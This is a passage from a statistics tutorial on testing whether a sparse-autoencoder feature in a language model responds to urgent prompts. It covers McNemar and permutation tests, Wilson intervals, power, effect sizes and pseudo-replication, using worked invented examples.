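The choice matters most near the threshold. Fagerland and colleagues describe a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had overreactive airways only afterwards and one only before. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and mid-p gives 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test, which seems too strong for a researcher who wants a guaranteed limit and has a result as clear as 14 against 1. Their argument for mid-p is good for a small study where the researcher expects a closer result, provided the researcher commits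 to mid-p before seeing the counts.

### How large the difference is

A p-value doesn't measure how often the feature fires. If the researcher had 5,000 pairs, and the feature fired only on the urgent prompt in 300 of them and only on the plain one in 200, the p-value would be about 0.00001, but the firing rates would differ by only 2 percentage points. In her sample of 20 pairs, the rates differ by 65 points, but the p-value is much larger.

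The feature fired on 85% of the urgent prompts, which is its sensitivity, and on 20% of the plain ones, which is its false-firing rate. Each rate is an estimate from 20 prompts, and a confidence interval shows how far off it might be. If we drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread this as a 95% probability that any one interval contains it.

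The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true one. If the feature fires on 17 of 20 prompts, the interval runs from 69% to 101%, though a rate can't exceed 100%. If it fires on all 20, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both problems in real results from a benchmark with 20 questions. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

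They recommend the Wilson interval, among others, for small samples. It keeps every possible true rate $r$ that lies close enough to the observed rate $\hat{p}$, using the standard error that $r$ itself would imply:

$$|\hat{p} - r| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 20$ this gives:

| Prompts | Fires on | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
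| Plain | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |

The data are compatible with a feature that misses a third of urgent requests and fires on two-fifths of plain ones, but also with one that makes few errors of either kind. If the feature had fired on 170 of 200 urgent requests and 40 of 200 plain ones, the rates would be the same, but the intervals would shrink to 79% to 89% for urgent requests and 15% to 26% for plain ones.

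Bowyer and colleagues also tested Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about which rates are plausible and update it with the data. If all rates are equally plausible at the start, the interval for 17 out of 20 is again 64% to 95%. They advise against the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, which would be 62% to 97% here, because it is usually wider than necessary.

Each Wilson interval describes one rate and doesn't use the pairing, so comparing the two intervals can't replace the McNemar test. They can overlap even when the difference is significant. The researcher can also calculate an interval for the difference itself using Newcombe's method for pairs, which combines the two Wilson intervals and adjusts for how often the paired results agree. The resulting interval is wide, about 33 to 81 percentage points, but all of it is well above zero.

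### How many pairs to test

A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a stated size. Researchers often aim for 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. A survey of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time.

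To plan a study, the researcher has to guess the true firing rates. Suppose she guesses 60% on urgent prompts and 20% on plain ones, and assumes that the two results in a pair are independent. She would then expect the feature to fire only on the urgent prompt in $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of pairs, and only on the plain one in $0.4 \times 0.2 = 8\%$.

Give each pair a score of 1 if only the urgent prompt fires, −1 if only the plain one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in firing rates, $d = 0.48 - 0.08 = 0.40$. The share of disagreeing pairs is $s = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56$. If urgency made no difference, the variance of a score would be $s$, so the average over $n$ pairs is significant at 0.05 when it is more than about $1.96\sqrt{s/n}$ from zero. Under her guess, the variance is $s - d^2 = 0.40$. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true average must exceed it by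 0.84 standard errors:

$$d = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s}{n}} + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{s - d^2}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.56} + 0.84\sqrt{0.40}}{0.40}\right)^2 \approx 25.$$

The number rises quickly as the gap narrows. The same formula, still assuming independence within pairs, gives:

| True firing rates | Gap | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 40 points | 25 |
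| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 100 |
| 30% and 20% | 10 points | 296 |
| 25% and 20% | 5 points | about 1,100 |

Halving the gap between the two firing rates roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Fewer pairs are enough if the feature tends to fire on both prompts in a pair or on neither. For example, suppose the feature fires on 60% of urgent prompts and 20% of plain ones. If it fires on the urgent prompt in every pair where it fires on the plain one, the number of pairs needed falls from 25 to about 17.

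These figures rely on a normal approximation, which treats the average score as following a bell curve. If we instead calculate power from every possible outcome for 25 pairs, with the guessed rates of 60% and 20%, the exact McNemar test has about 75% power and the mid-p version about 82%. The exact test needs about 28 pairs to reach 80%. When no formula fits the design, Card and colleagues suggest simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of artificial samples using the guessed rates, runs the planned test on each, and counts how many results are significant.

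Formulas can also give too few pairs. Kotawala uses a shorter one that puts the smaller variance, $s - d^2$, in both places. It works well for gaps of a few percentage points, which are common on leaderboards, but for a 40-point gap it gives 20 pairs, enough for only about 62% power with the exact test. Kotawala also warns about adapting calculators made for separate samples. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 within pairs, the test needs 1,028 pairs. Taking the per-group figure from two popular programs, G\*Power and R's pwr, and multiplying it by one minus the correlation gives 515. The programs are correct, but their figure is for one group and leaves out the variance of the other.

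Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With ten pairs and true firing rates of 60% and 20%, the exact test has about 20% power. To reach significance in the expected direction, the urgent prompts must lead by at least six pairs, a gap of 60 points. Every such result therefore overstates the true 40-point gap by at least half. Card and colleagues warn about this exaggeration and also against calculating power from the observed result. The researcher should base her guess at the true rates on a pilot study or earlier work.

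### The smallest p-value a design can reach

The five-pair pilot was too small to give a significant result. In general, if the feature fires on only one prompt in $n$ pairs, the best possible result is that all $n$ point the same way, and the exact two-sided p-value is then

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

| Disagreeing pairs | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.002 |
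| 15 | 0.00006 |
| 20 | 0.000002 |

The exact test therefore needs at least six disagreeing pairs to reach 0.05. The smallest possible p-value is half as large in the mid-p version, so five pairs are enough. Scanning thousands of features requires much stricter thresholds, as a later section explains. At a threshold of one in a million, the exact test would need at least 21 disagreeing pairs.

Here $n$ counts only disagreeing pairs, so a large study can still have too few of them if the feature rarely fires. Suppose a feature fires on 5% of urgent prompts and never on plain ones. The researcher would need 120 pairs to get six disagreeing ones on average, and even then she would get fewer than six almost half the time.

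## Testing how strongly the feature fires

Counting how many prompts make a feature fire treats an activation of 0.1 the same as an activation of 10, which discards useful information for some features. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was active. Arabic script's share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. An urgency feature could behave similarly, activating weakly on requests of any kind and strongly on urgent ones, and a researcher who only counts firings could miss the difference.

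### Why activations are awkward data

Many familiar tests work best on numbers that follow a bell curve. Activations don't, because most of them are exactly zero. In the invented example, the feature's activation is zero on 19 of the 40 prompts.

The activations above zero usually have a long right tail, with many small values and a few very large ones. The post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates, by eye from a graph, that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are strong enough for its label to fit. The mean of such data can be far from every value. If nine prompts have an activation of 1 and a tenth has 41, the mean is 5.

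The scale of activations also differs between features and between models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that reappeared when the autoencoder was trained again fired more often on average than those that didn't, and more of them had very high mean activations when they fired. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the internal state had an average length of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. Unless the autoencoder rescales its input, an activation of 5 would be tiny in the Qwen model and substantial in the Llama model.

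### Matched pairs: the sign-flip test

A permutation test avoids the bell curve by rearranging the data themselves. Suppose the researcher runs a pilot on eight new matched pairs and records the maximum activation in each prompt. She subtracts the plain prompt's value from the urgent one's and gets these invented differences:

2.1, 0, 3.4, 1.2, −0.3, 2.6, 0.9, 1.8

The eight differences add up to 11.7. Swapping the two prompts in a pair only changes the sign of that pair's difference, so under the null hypothesis all $2^8 = 256$ patterns of signs are equally likely. The p-value is the share of patterns whose sum is at least as far from zero as 11.7.

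She can find them by hand. With every sign positive, the sum is 12.3. Turning one difference negative lowers the sum by twice its size, so a negative 0.3 gives 11.7, which is the observed result. The next smallest difference is 0.9, and making it negative gives 10.5, which is too low. Only two arrangements of the seven non-zero differences therefore reach 11.7. The zero can take either sign without changing the sum, which makes four patterns, and their four mirror images reach −11.7 or lower:

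$$p = \frac{8}{256} \approx 0.031.$$

The McNemar test, which uses only the signs, would have given her a p-value of 16/128, or 0.125, for six positive differences and one negative one. The sign-flip test gives a smaller p-value because the negative difference is the smallest in magnitude.

Pairs with a difference of zero add no evidence. With seven non-zero differences, the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^7$, or about 0.016.

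### Ranks, means and one huge value

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the size of each difference with its rank. The researcher drops the zero and ranks the other seven differences from smallest to largest, ignoring signs. The only negative difference, −0.3, has rank 1, so the negative ranks add up to 1. Of the $2^7 = 128$ possible sign patterns, two give a total of 1 or less: the observed one and the one with no negative differences. Doubling that count to include the opposite direction gives a two-sided p-value of 4/128, again 0.031.

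The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. The mean is 1.4625. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the differences spread around their mean, is 1.265, and dividing it by $\sqrt{8}$ gives the standard error:

$$t = \frac{1.4625}{1.265/\sqrt{8}} \approx 3.27.$$

If the differences came from a bell curve centered on zero, a value of $t$ at least this far from zero would occur about 1.4% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.014. This is lower than the sign-flip test could give for any seven non-zero differences. The p-value can be this low because the t-test assumes a bell curve, and eight differences are too few to check that assumption.

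All three tests assume that the pairs are independent. The sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests also assume that, under the null hypothesis, a difference of a given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. The t-test also assumes that the differences are normally distributed, or that the sample is large enough for their mean to be approximately normal.

Replacing one of the eight values shows how the tests handle the long right tail:

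| Change to the data | Sign-flip | Wilcoxon | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 3.4 becomes 34 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.24 |
| −0.3 becomes −30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

In the second row, the new value favors urgency even more than the old one, but the t-test is no longer significant. A very large difference raises the mean, but it also raises the standard deviation. *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests* (Wisler and Ghosh, 2026) shows that as one value grows without limit, $t$ approaches 1, however strong the evidence from the other pairs. With eight pairs, a $t$ of 1 gives a p-value of about 0.35.

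They also calculate which added value would raise $t$ the most. For a sample of ten with a mean of one standard deviation, that value is only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, so an extreme value would raise $t$ less than an ordinary one. By their analysis, an outlier can make a result significant only if it is in the same direction as the effect, the sample has at least about 15 values, and the mean is at most half a standard deviation. In small paired studies, then, a huge activation is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

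The third row shows that outliers can distort a permutation test too. The −30 outweighs the other seven differences combined, so every sign pattern gives a sum at least as far from zero as the observed one. The Wilcoxon test reduces the outlier's influence because it gives −30 only the top rank of seven. A researcher who expects such values can choose the Wilcoxon test in advance. She should also check where they come from, since the massive activations at first tokens and punctuation can produce them.

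### Separate sets: shuffling the labels

With two unrelated sets of prompts, there are no pairs to swap, but the researcher can shuffle the labels "urgent" and "plain" among all the prompts. Take four prompts of each kind, with invented activations:

| Set | Activations |
|---|---|
| Urgent | 0, 1.5, 4.0, 6.2 |
| Plain | 0, 0, 0.8, 2.0 |

There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight prompts to call urgent. In 18 of them, the difference between the two means is at least as large as the observed difference, in either direction, so the p-value is 18/70, or about 0.26.

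The Mann–Whitney test uses ranks instead of means. It compares each urgent prompt with each plain one and counts how often the urgent prompt has the higher activation, with a tie counting as half. Here the count is 12 out of 16, and the count expected by chance is 8. When the labels are shuffled, 22 of the 70 arrangements give a count at least as far from 8, so the p-value is about 0.31. Many programs calculate this p-value with a formula that assumes few ties. A typical feature has many zeros, which tie with each other, so the researcher should use a version that corrects for ties, or shuffle the labels.

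Larger sets have too many arrangements to list. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared two ways of training autoencoders, with 13 training runs of each. The 26 results can be split into two groups of 13 in about 10.4 million ways. In such cases, researchers usually take a random sample of $m$ shuffles and count the number $b$ that give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

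The obvious p-value would be $b/m$, but it is too small. The real labeling is itself one of the possible arrangements. If the null hypothesis is true, it is equally likely to take any position when all $m + 1$ results, the real one and the $m$ shuffled ones, are ordered from most to least extreme. The probability that at most $b$ shuffles match or beat it is therefore

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

With 20 shuffles, $b/m$ is 0.05 or less whenever $b$ is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis, this happens with probability 2/21, so the false-positive rate is 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%.

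Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, work through a one-sided comparison of two groups of five, using 100 random shuffles:

| Shuffles at least as extreme | $b/m$ | Exact p-value | $(b+1)/(m+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.0475 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0574 | 0.0594 |

The formula is slightly conservative because random shuffles can repeat an arrangement or reproduce the real one. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that it is exact if all the arrangements are distinct and none duplicates the real one. The formula becomes a plain fraction when the real arrangement is added to the list of shuffles.

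The error in $b/m$ matters more as the number of tests grows. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none of which differs between two groups. With 1,000 shuffles per gene, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero, and they would still look significant after any correction for the number of tests. With the same number of shuffles, about 16 features would get a p-value of zero in a dictionary of 16,384 features, even if none responded to the property.

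Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 200 shuffles to test features that distinguish a Qwen model's answers to introspective questions from its answers to practical ones. The smallest p-value possible with 200 shuffles is 1/201, just under 0.005. They shuffled about 4,000 answers individually, but the answers came from only 40 prompts. Answers to the same prompt are related, as the next section explains, so a stricter test would keep each prompt's answers together when shuffling.

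### How large the difference is

In the eight-pair pilot, activations are 1.46 higher on average for the urgent prompts. The researcher can estimate the uncertainty in this figure with the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. A computer draws eight differences at random from the eight within-pair differences, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It records their mean and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these means, from about 0.6 to 2.3, is the bootstrap interval.

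The bootstrap doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve, but it does require a sample that represents the population. With only eight pairs, the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow. The t-test's interval, which allows for the small sample, runs from 0.4 to 2.5. If the population contains a rare, huge activation that none of the eight pairs included, resampling won't reveal it.

A difference of 1.46 is hard to compare across features with different scales. Cohen's d divides the difference in means by a standard deviation:

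$$d = \frac{\text{difference in means}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

For matched pairs, researchers often use the standard deviation of the differences, which gives $1.4625/1.265 \approx 1.16$ here. For separate sets, they usually combine the standard deviations of the two sets. The two versions can give very different results, so the researcher should state which one she used.

Changing 3.4 to 34 raises the mean difference from 1.46 to 5.29 but lowers d from 1.16 to 0.45. The standard deviation is sensitive to this change because it uses squared distances, so a few extreme values can dominate it. Extreme values can also dominate measures of how well an autoencoder works. In one Qwen model, Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders captured 99.96% of the variation in the internal state but missed 33% of the variation outside the single direction that massive activations dominate.

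A group of zeros causes the opposite problem because it has no spread. Suppose two features have zero activation on all 20 plain prompts. The first has an activation of 0.010 on half of the 20 urgent prompts and 0.012 on the other half. The second has an activation of 20 on half of the urgent prompts and zero on the rest.

| Feature | Difference in means | Cohen's d | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
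| Weak but steady | 0.011 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Strong but patchy | 10 | 1.4 | 0.75 |

The first feature's d is about eleven times the second's, although its activations are negligible. Some people divide by the standard deviation of the activations on the plain prompts alone, which is even less stable. If 19 plain prompts have an activation of 0, one has 0.1, and the urgent prompts average 2, d is about 89. Changing the 0.1 to 0.2 would lower d to about 45.

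Standardizing each feature's activations doesn't solve this. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) converts activations to z-scores by subtracting the feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and drops features with no variation, which prevents division by zero. But if a feature fires on just one of 40 prompts, split evenly between two sets, the sets' mean z-scores will differ by about 0.32 whether that activation is 0.01 or 100. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used raw differences for their shuffling test because the spread across features in shuffled data was mostly noise, and dividing by it inflated the scores. Researchers also use Cohen's d to choose features, which a later section discusses.

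The last column of the table is the area under the ROC curve. To draw the curve, the researcher raises the threshold for firing and plots the sensitivity at each threshold against the false-firing rate. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen urgent prompt has a higher activation than a randomly chosen plain one, with ties counting as half. It is therefore the Mann–Whitney count divided by the number of comparisons, which is 12/16, or 0.75, for the four urgent and four plain prompts. A value of 0.5 means that neither set tends to have higher activations, and 1 means that every urgent prompt has a higher activation than every plain one.

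The ROC area depends only on the order of the activations, so a huge activation can't distort it. But the weak feature in the table gets a perfect score, and a feature that fires rarely scores close to 0.5. A feature that fires on 10% of urgent prompts and never on plain ones has an area of only 0.55, since most comparisons are ties at zero. The researcher should report the area together with the raw difference and the two firing rates.

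### How much the assumptions matter

Researchers disagree about how closely data must fit a bell curve. In *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils*, Knief and Forstmeier (2021) cite a textbook by Gelman and Hill that ranks normality as generally the least important assumption in regression, and Osborne and Waters, who want researchers to test it every time. Knief and Forstmeier agree with the textbook. They simulated ten kinds of data, some with many zeros or long tails, in samples of 10 to 1,000, and found that the p-values were usually reliable. They worry more about specialized alternative methods, which can produce false positives when researchers overlook that some observations are related. *Regression assumptions in clinical psychology research practice* says problems are likely mainly in small samples, and *Statistical Assumptions of Substantive Analyses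 Across the General Linear Model* reports that t-tests are reliable unless the data depart severely from a bell curve.

Knief and Forstmeier identify an important exception, which occurs when an extreme outcome coincides with an extreme value of the predictor. This can't happen if the predictor is a label and the two sets are the same size, but it can if one set is much smaller. Suppose a feature doesn't fire on any of 1,000 ordinary passages but fires on one of five urgent prompts. The standard t-test for separate sets gives a $t$ of about 16 and a p-value far below one in a trillion. Shuffling the labels gives a p-value of 5/1,005, or about 0.005, because that is the probability that the one firing would land among the five urgent prompts if the label made no difference. Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different spreads, errs in the other direction, with a $t$ of 1.

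The usual 95% interval for a correlation can be misleading even when the observations are independent and there are no outliers. Many people who study the internals of language models worry only about those two problems, which works reasonably well for comparing two means but not for correlations. Suppose a researcher has people rate the urgency of each prompt and correlates the ratings with the activations. The interval assumes that both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship. If their joint distribution has heavier tails, the interval can be much too narrow, and a larger sample won't fix it. For a heavy-tailed relative of the bell curve, the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the interval contains the true correlation only about 74% of the time in very large samples.

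The problem mostly affects confidence intervals. If the ratings and activations are independent, the usual test for a correlation of zero remains accurate in large samples. A bootstrap interval is a better default for estimating the strength of a correlation. A Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, limits the influence of outliers, but it measures whether two quantities rise together rather than how closely they follow a straight line.

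When comparing activations in a small sample, a researcher gains little by using a t-test instead of a permutation test, which takes a computer seconds and doesn't assume that the activations follow a bell curve. Neither test corrects for prompts that are related to each other.

### When to separate firing from strength

A mean activation combines how often the feature fires with how strongly it does so, and the two can cancel out:

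| Prompts | Firing rate | Mean when firing | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| Plain | 25% | 8 | 2 |

Urgency doubles the firing rate and halves the strength, so a test of the overall means would probably find nothing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which evaluates autoencoders on artificial data, sets firing rate and strength separately. Each artificial feature has its own probability of firing, and when it fires, its strength is drawn from a bell curve with its own mean and spread, with negative values set to zero.

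Splitting the analysis into two tests makes sense when a feature is zero on many prompts and the researcher wants to know whether the property changes how often the feature fires or how strongly. She first tests the firing rates with the methods of the previous section, then compares activations among the prompts on which the feature fires. Because there are two tests, she might use a significance level of 0.025 for each. If the feature fires on nearly every prompt, or the claim is about total activation, one test of all the values is enough.

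The second part, the mean activation when the feature fires, is harder to interpret because urgency can change which prompts are averaged. Suppose a ReLU feature has pre-activations of −1, −1 and 4 on three plain prompts, and urgency adds 2 to each. The feature fires on one plain prompt, with an activation of 4, and on all three urgent ones, with activations of 1, 1 and 6. Urgency increased every pre-activation, but the mean when firing drops from 4 to about 2.7 because it now includes the two weak activations.

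With matched pairs, the researcher can avoid this by comparing strength only in pairs where the feature fires on both prompts. The result then applies only to documents that activate the feature even without urgency. The invented example has three such pairs, so the smallest possible p-value from a sign-flip test is 2/8, or 0.25. A significant result at 0.05 requires at least six. At the same rate, she would need about 40 pairs in total to expect that many.

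## Counting independent observations

The tests so far assume that the prompts, or the pairs, are independent, and it is easy to break this assumption without noticing. Suppose the researcher runs each of her 40 prompts ten times. The network is deterministic, so the repeats give identical results and add no information about urgency. But if she counts each run as a separate observation, 17 of 20 against 4 of 20 becomes 170 of 200 against 40 of 200. The pairs in which the feature fires on only one prompt go from 14 against 1 to 140 against 10, and the exact McNemar p-value drops from 0.001 to about $2 \times 10^{-30}$.

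Two observations are independent if, once you know the rates in the population, knowing one result doesn't help you predict the other. In the spreadsheet of 200 pairs, the first run of each pair lets you predict the other nine perfectly.

To repeat the urgency test, the researcher has to draw new requests. A chemist who repeats a measurement gets a more accurate result by averaging the readings, because the instrument's error varies between them. A psychologist who repeats an experiment recruits new people. Running the same prompt again neither averages out measurement error nor adds a new sample.

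Counting related measurements as if they were independent is called pseudo-replication, a term from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, applied it to tests of treatments that were not replicated or whose replicates were not independent. For example, 50 water samples from one heated pond and 50 from one unheated pond are good evidence of how the two ponds differ, but poor evidence that heating caused the difference. Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies and found pseudo-replication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

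Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that concern about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of randomization, independence and hypothesis testing. The objection has some merit when the dispute is about how broad a claim the researcher meant to make, which she can settle by stating the claim's scope. But it doesn't justify counting ten identical runs as ten independent observations.

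### From tokens to writers

Identical runs are the extreme case. Other measurements are related less closely, because they share only some of what determines the activation:

| Related measurements | What they share |
|---|---|
| Tokens in one prompt | Much of the preceding text |
| Sampled answers to one prompt | The prompt |
| Paraphrases of one sentence | Its meaning and subject |
| Prompts from one template | The sentence around the blank |
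| Prompts by one person or one model | Habits of wording |

A model's internal states at tokens in the same text can be so alike that a single state is enough to identify the text. In one demonstration, a small reasoning model answered 50 multiple-choice questions, producing over 10,000 tokens. Given the model's internal state at a single token, a simple classifier identified the answer it came from more than 90% of the time, while guessing would have been right about 2% of the time. A more complex classifier was right only 65% of the time, so accuracy depends on the method, but both results are far above chance.

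Treating tokens from the same answer as independent can also ruin the test of a classifier. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to predict from the model's state at each token whether its answer is correct, and she splits the tokens from 50 answers at random into training and test sets. Tokens from the same answer can then appear in both sets, so the classifier can score well by matching test tokens to answers it was trained on, and then fail on a new answer. Keeping all the tokens from an answer in the same set prevents this. The urgency test avoids the problem by reducing each prompt to a single yes or no.

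Sampled answers to the same prompt do differ, but extra answers soon stop helping. Let $V_P$ be the variance between prompts and $V_A$ the variance between answers to the same prompt. With $K$ independent prompts and $R$ answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{V_P}{K} + \frac{V_A}{KR}.$$

Increasing $R$ shrinks only the second term. If both variances are 1, 20 prompts with one answer each give 0.1, and 20 prompts with ten answers each give 0.055. Using 40 prompts with one answer each gives 0.05, which is better than 0.055 and takes 40 answers instead of 200.

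Work on evaluating language models supports the same conclusion. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an analysis in which going from one answer to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. It also cites Miller's rule of averaging the answers to each question before computing the standard error across questions.

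Paraphrases give more information than reruns, since rewording can switch a feature off, but they still concern the same contract and the same request. Prompts from a template differ in subject but share their wording. Prompts from a single writer, human or model, form only one group, so however many there are, they can't be used to estimate how much the result would vary between writers.

### What related prompts are worth

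The design effect measures how much information the relationship costs. Give each matched pair the same score as in the power calculation: 1 if the feature fires only on the urgent prompt, −1 if only on the plain one, and 0 otherwise. If the variance of one score is $\sigma^2$, the sum of $m$ independent scores has variance $m\sigma^2$. If any two scores in a group have correlation $\rho$, each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered combinations of two different scores adds $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the sum is then

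$$m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

The part in brackets is the design effect, which Didenko and colleagues credit to Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. For the ten identical runs, $m = 10$ and $\rho = 1$, so the design effect is 10 and the 200 pairs are equivalent to 20 independent pairs.

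Now suppose the researcher built her 20 pairs from 4 templates, with 5 documents in each, and the correlation within a template is 0.5. The design effect is

$$1 + (5-1) \times 0.5 = 3,$$

so the 20 pairs are worth about 6.7 independent ones. The true standard error is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times the one she would calculate by ignoring the templates. By the normal approximation, a test at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 26% of the time.

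Adding documents to the same templates hardly helps:

| Templates | Pairs from each | Total pairs | Independent pairs they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

With four templates and a correlation of 0.5, the sample would be equivalent to at most eight independent pairs, however many documents it included. Writing 20 templates takes longer than filling in 4, but much less time than collecting 400 pairs that are equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones.

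For matched pairs, the scores are differences, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If a template makes the feature fire whether or not the request is urgent, the subtraction removes that effect. The correlation is positive when urgency changes the feature's activation more in some templates than in others. With separate sets, nothing is subtracted, so a template's general tendency to activate the feature also contributes to $\rho$.

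### The claim decides what to count

If the claim is about new templates, the researcher's sample contains four templates, however many documents she puts in them. The best possible result is that all four favor the urgent prompts, and the two-sided sign test then gives

$$p = \frac{2}{2^4} = 0.125.$$

She would need at least six templates to reach 0.05 with this test. But the 20 pairs can count separately if she claims only that urgency makes the feature fire in these four templates and she chose the documents for each pair independently.

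Abadie and others, whom Didenko and colleagues cite, make the same point about groups in general. Whether to adjust for groups depends on how the researcher drew the sample and assigned the treatment, and correlation within the groups is not enough to decide it. The researcher can therefore choose the unit before seeing any activations.

A small study of a Gemma 3 model shows why this choice matters. Ten abstract words, such as "censorship", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone", activated almost separate sets of features in a dictionary of about 16,000. But the abstract words all appeared in sentences like "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is", and the concrete words in sentences like "One of the components of limestone is". Each group had ten words but only one sentence frame, so the frames could have caused some of the separation.

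The experimenter then put the same 20 words into five frames, including the original, making 100 prompts. Overlap was the number of features active for both kinds of word divided by the number active for either. It was 0.059 with the original and about 0.17 to 0.24 with more neutral frames, such as "Tell me about limestone". It was 0.154 for single words without a frame, and 0.325 in about 280 Wikipedia sentences, measured at the word itself. The two kinds of word still activated mostly different features, but the original framing had exaggerated the difference.

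In at least four of the five frames, 57 individual features were also consistently more active on the concrete words, and 18 on the abstract ones. All 75 were active in the Wikipedia sentences too, but the experimenter didn't check whether they were still more active on the same kind of word.

Yet about 30% of these features seemed to reflect coincidences in the word list. One had the label "the letter m", which several of the concrete words contain. Varying the frame can't expose such a feature, because the 100 prompts still contain only 20 different words. For a claim about abstract and concrete words in general, the sample is only ten words of each kind.

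### Averaging and shuffling by group

The simplest remedy is to reduce each group to one number. Suppose the invented example's 20 pairs came from four templates, with these results:

| Template | Only urgent fires | Only plain fires | Both fire | Neither fires | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.2 |

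The totals are the same as before, so the McNemar test still gives a p-value of 0.001. But the evidence comes from three templates, and the fourth shows a slight effect in the opposite direction. A t-test on the four average scores gives a p-value of about 0.11.

Averaging works for other measures as well. Suppose a researcher tests whether two features tend to be active on the same tokens, using 20 answers of 10,000 tokens each. The correlation between the features is positive in 11 answers and negative in 9. Counting each answer once gives a sign-test p-value of 0.82. Pooling the tokens would make the difference look decisive, with 110,000 tokens from answers with a positive correlation and 90,000 from answers with a negative one.

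A permutation test can account for the groups by swapping the labels within each group together. For the four templates, the researcher swaps "urgent" and "plain" in all five pairs of a template at once, which reverses the sign of that template's average score. Of the 16 possible patterns of signs, two give a sum of at least the observed 2.6 and two give a sum of −2.6 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 4/16, or 0.25. Swapping the pairs one at a time would ignore the possibility that the effect of urgency differs between templates.

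When the prompts with and without the property are separate sets, the researcher shuffles the labels of whole groups, such as all the answers to one prompt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's test instead shuffled about 4,000 answers to 40 prompts individually. If each prompt had 100 answers and the correlation between them was only 0.1, the design effect would be 10.9, and the 4,000 answers would be worth about 370 independent ones. Shuffling the labels of the 40 prompts accounts for this correlation without requiring an estimate of it.

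*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* likewise counts each training run as one observation, because its claims are about training methods, even though some of its measurements cover a million tokens. With $n$ runs of each method, the smallest possible p-value is $2/\binom{2n}{n}$, however many tokens each run covers. The study used 13 runs per method because fewer could not reach its threshold of about 0.0000006.

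### Clustered standard errors

A researcher who wants to keep every pair in the calculation can instead correct the standard error. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for benchmarks with several questions about the same passage, or the same question in many languages. For scores $s_i$ with mean $\bar{s}$, in groups $g$, a basic version is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

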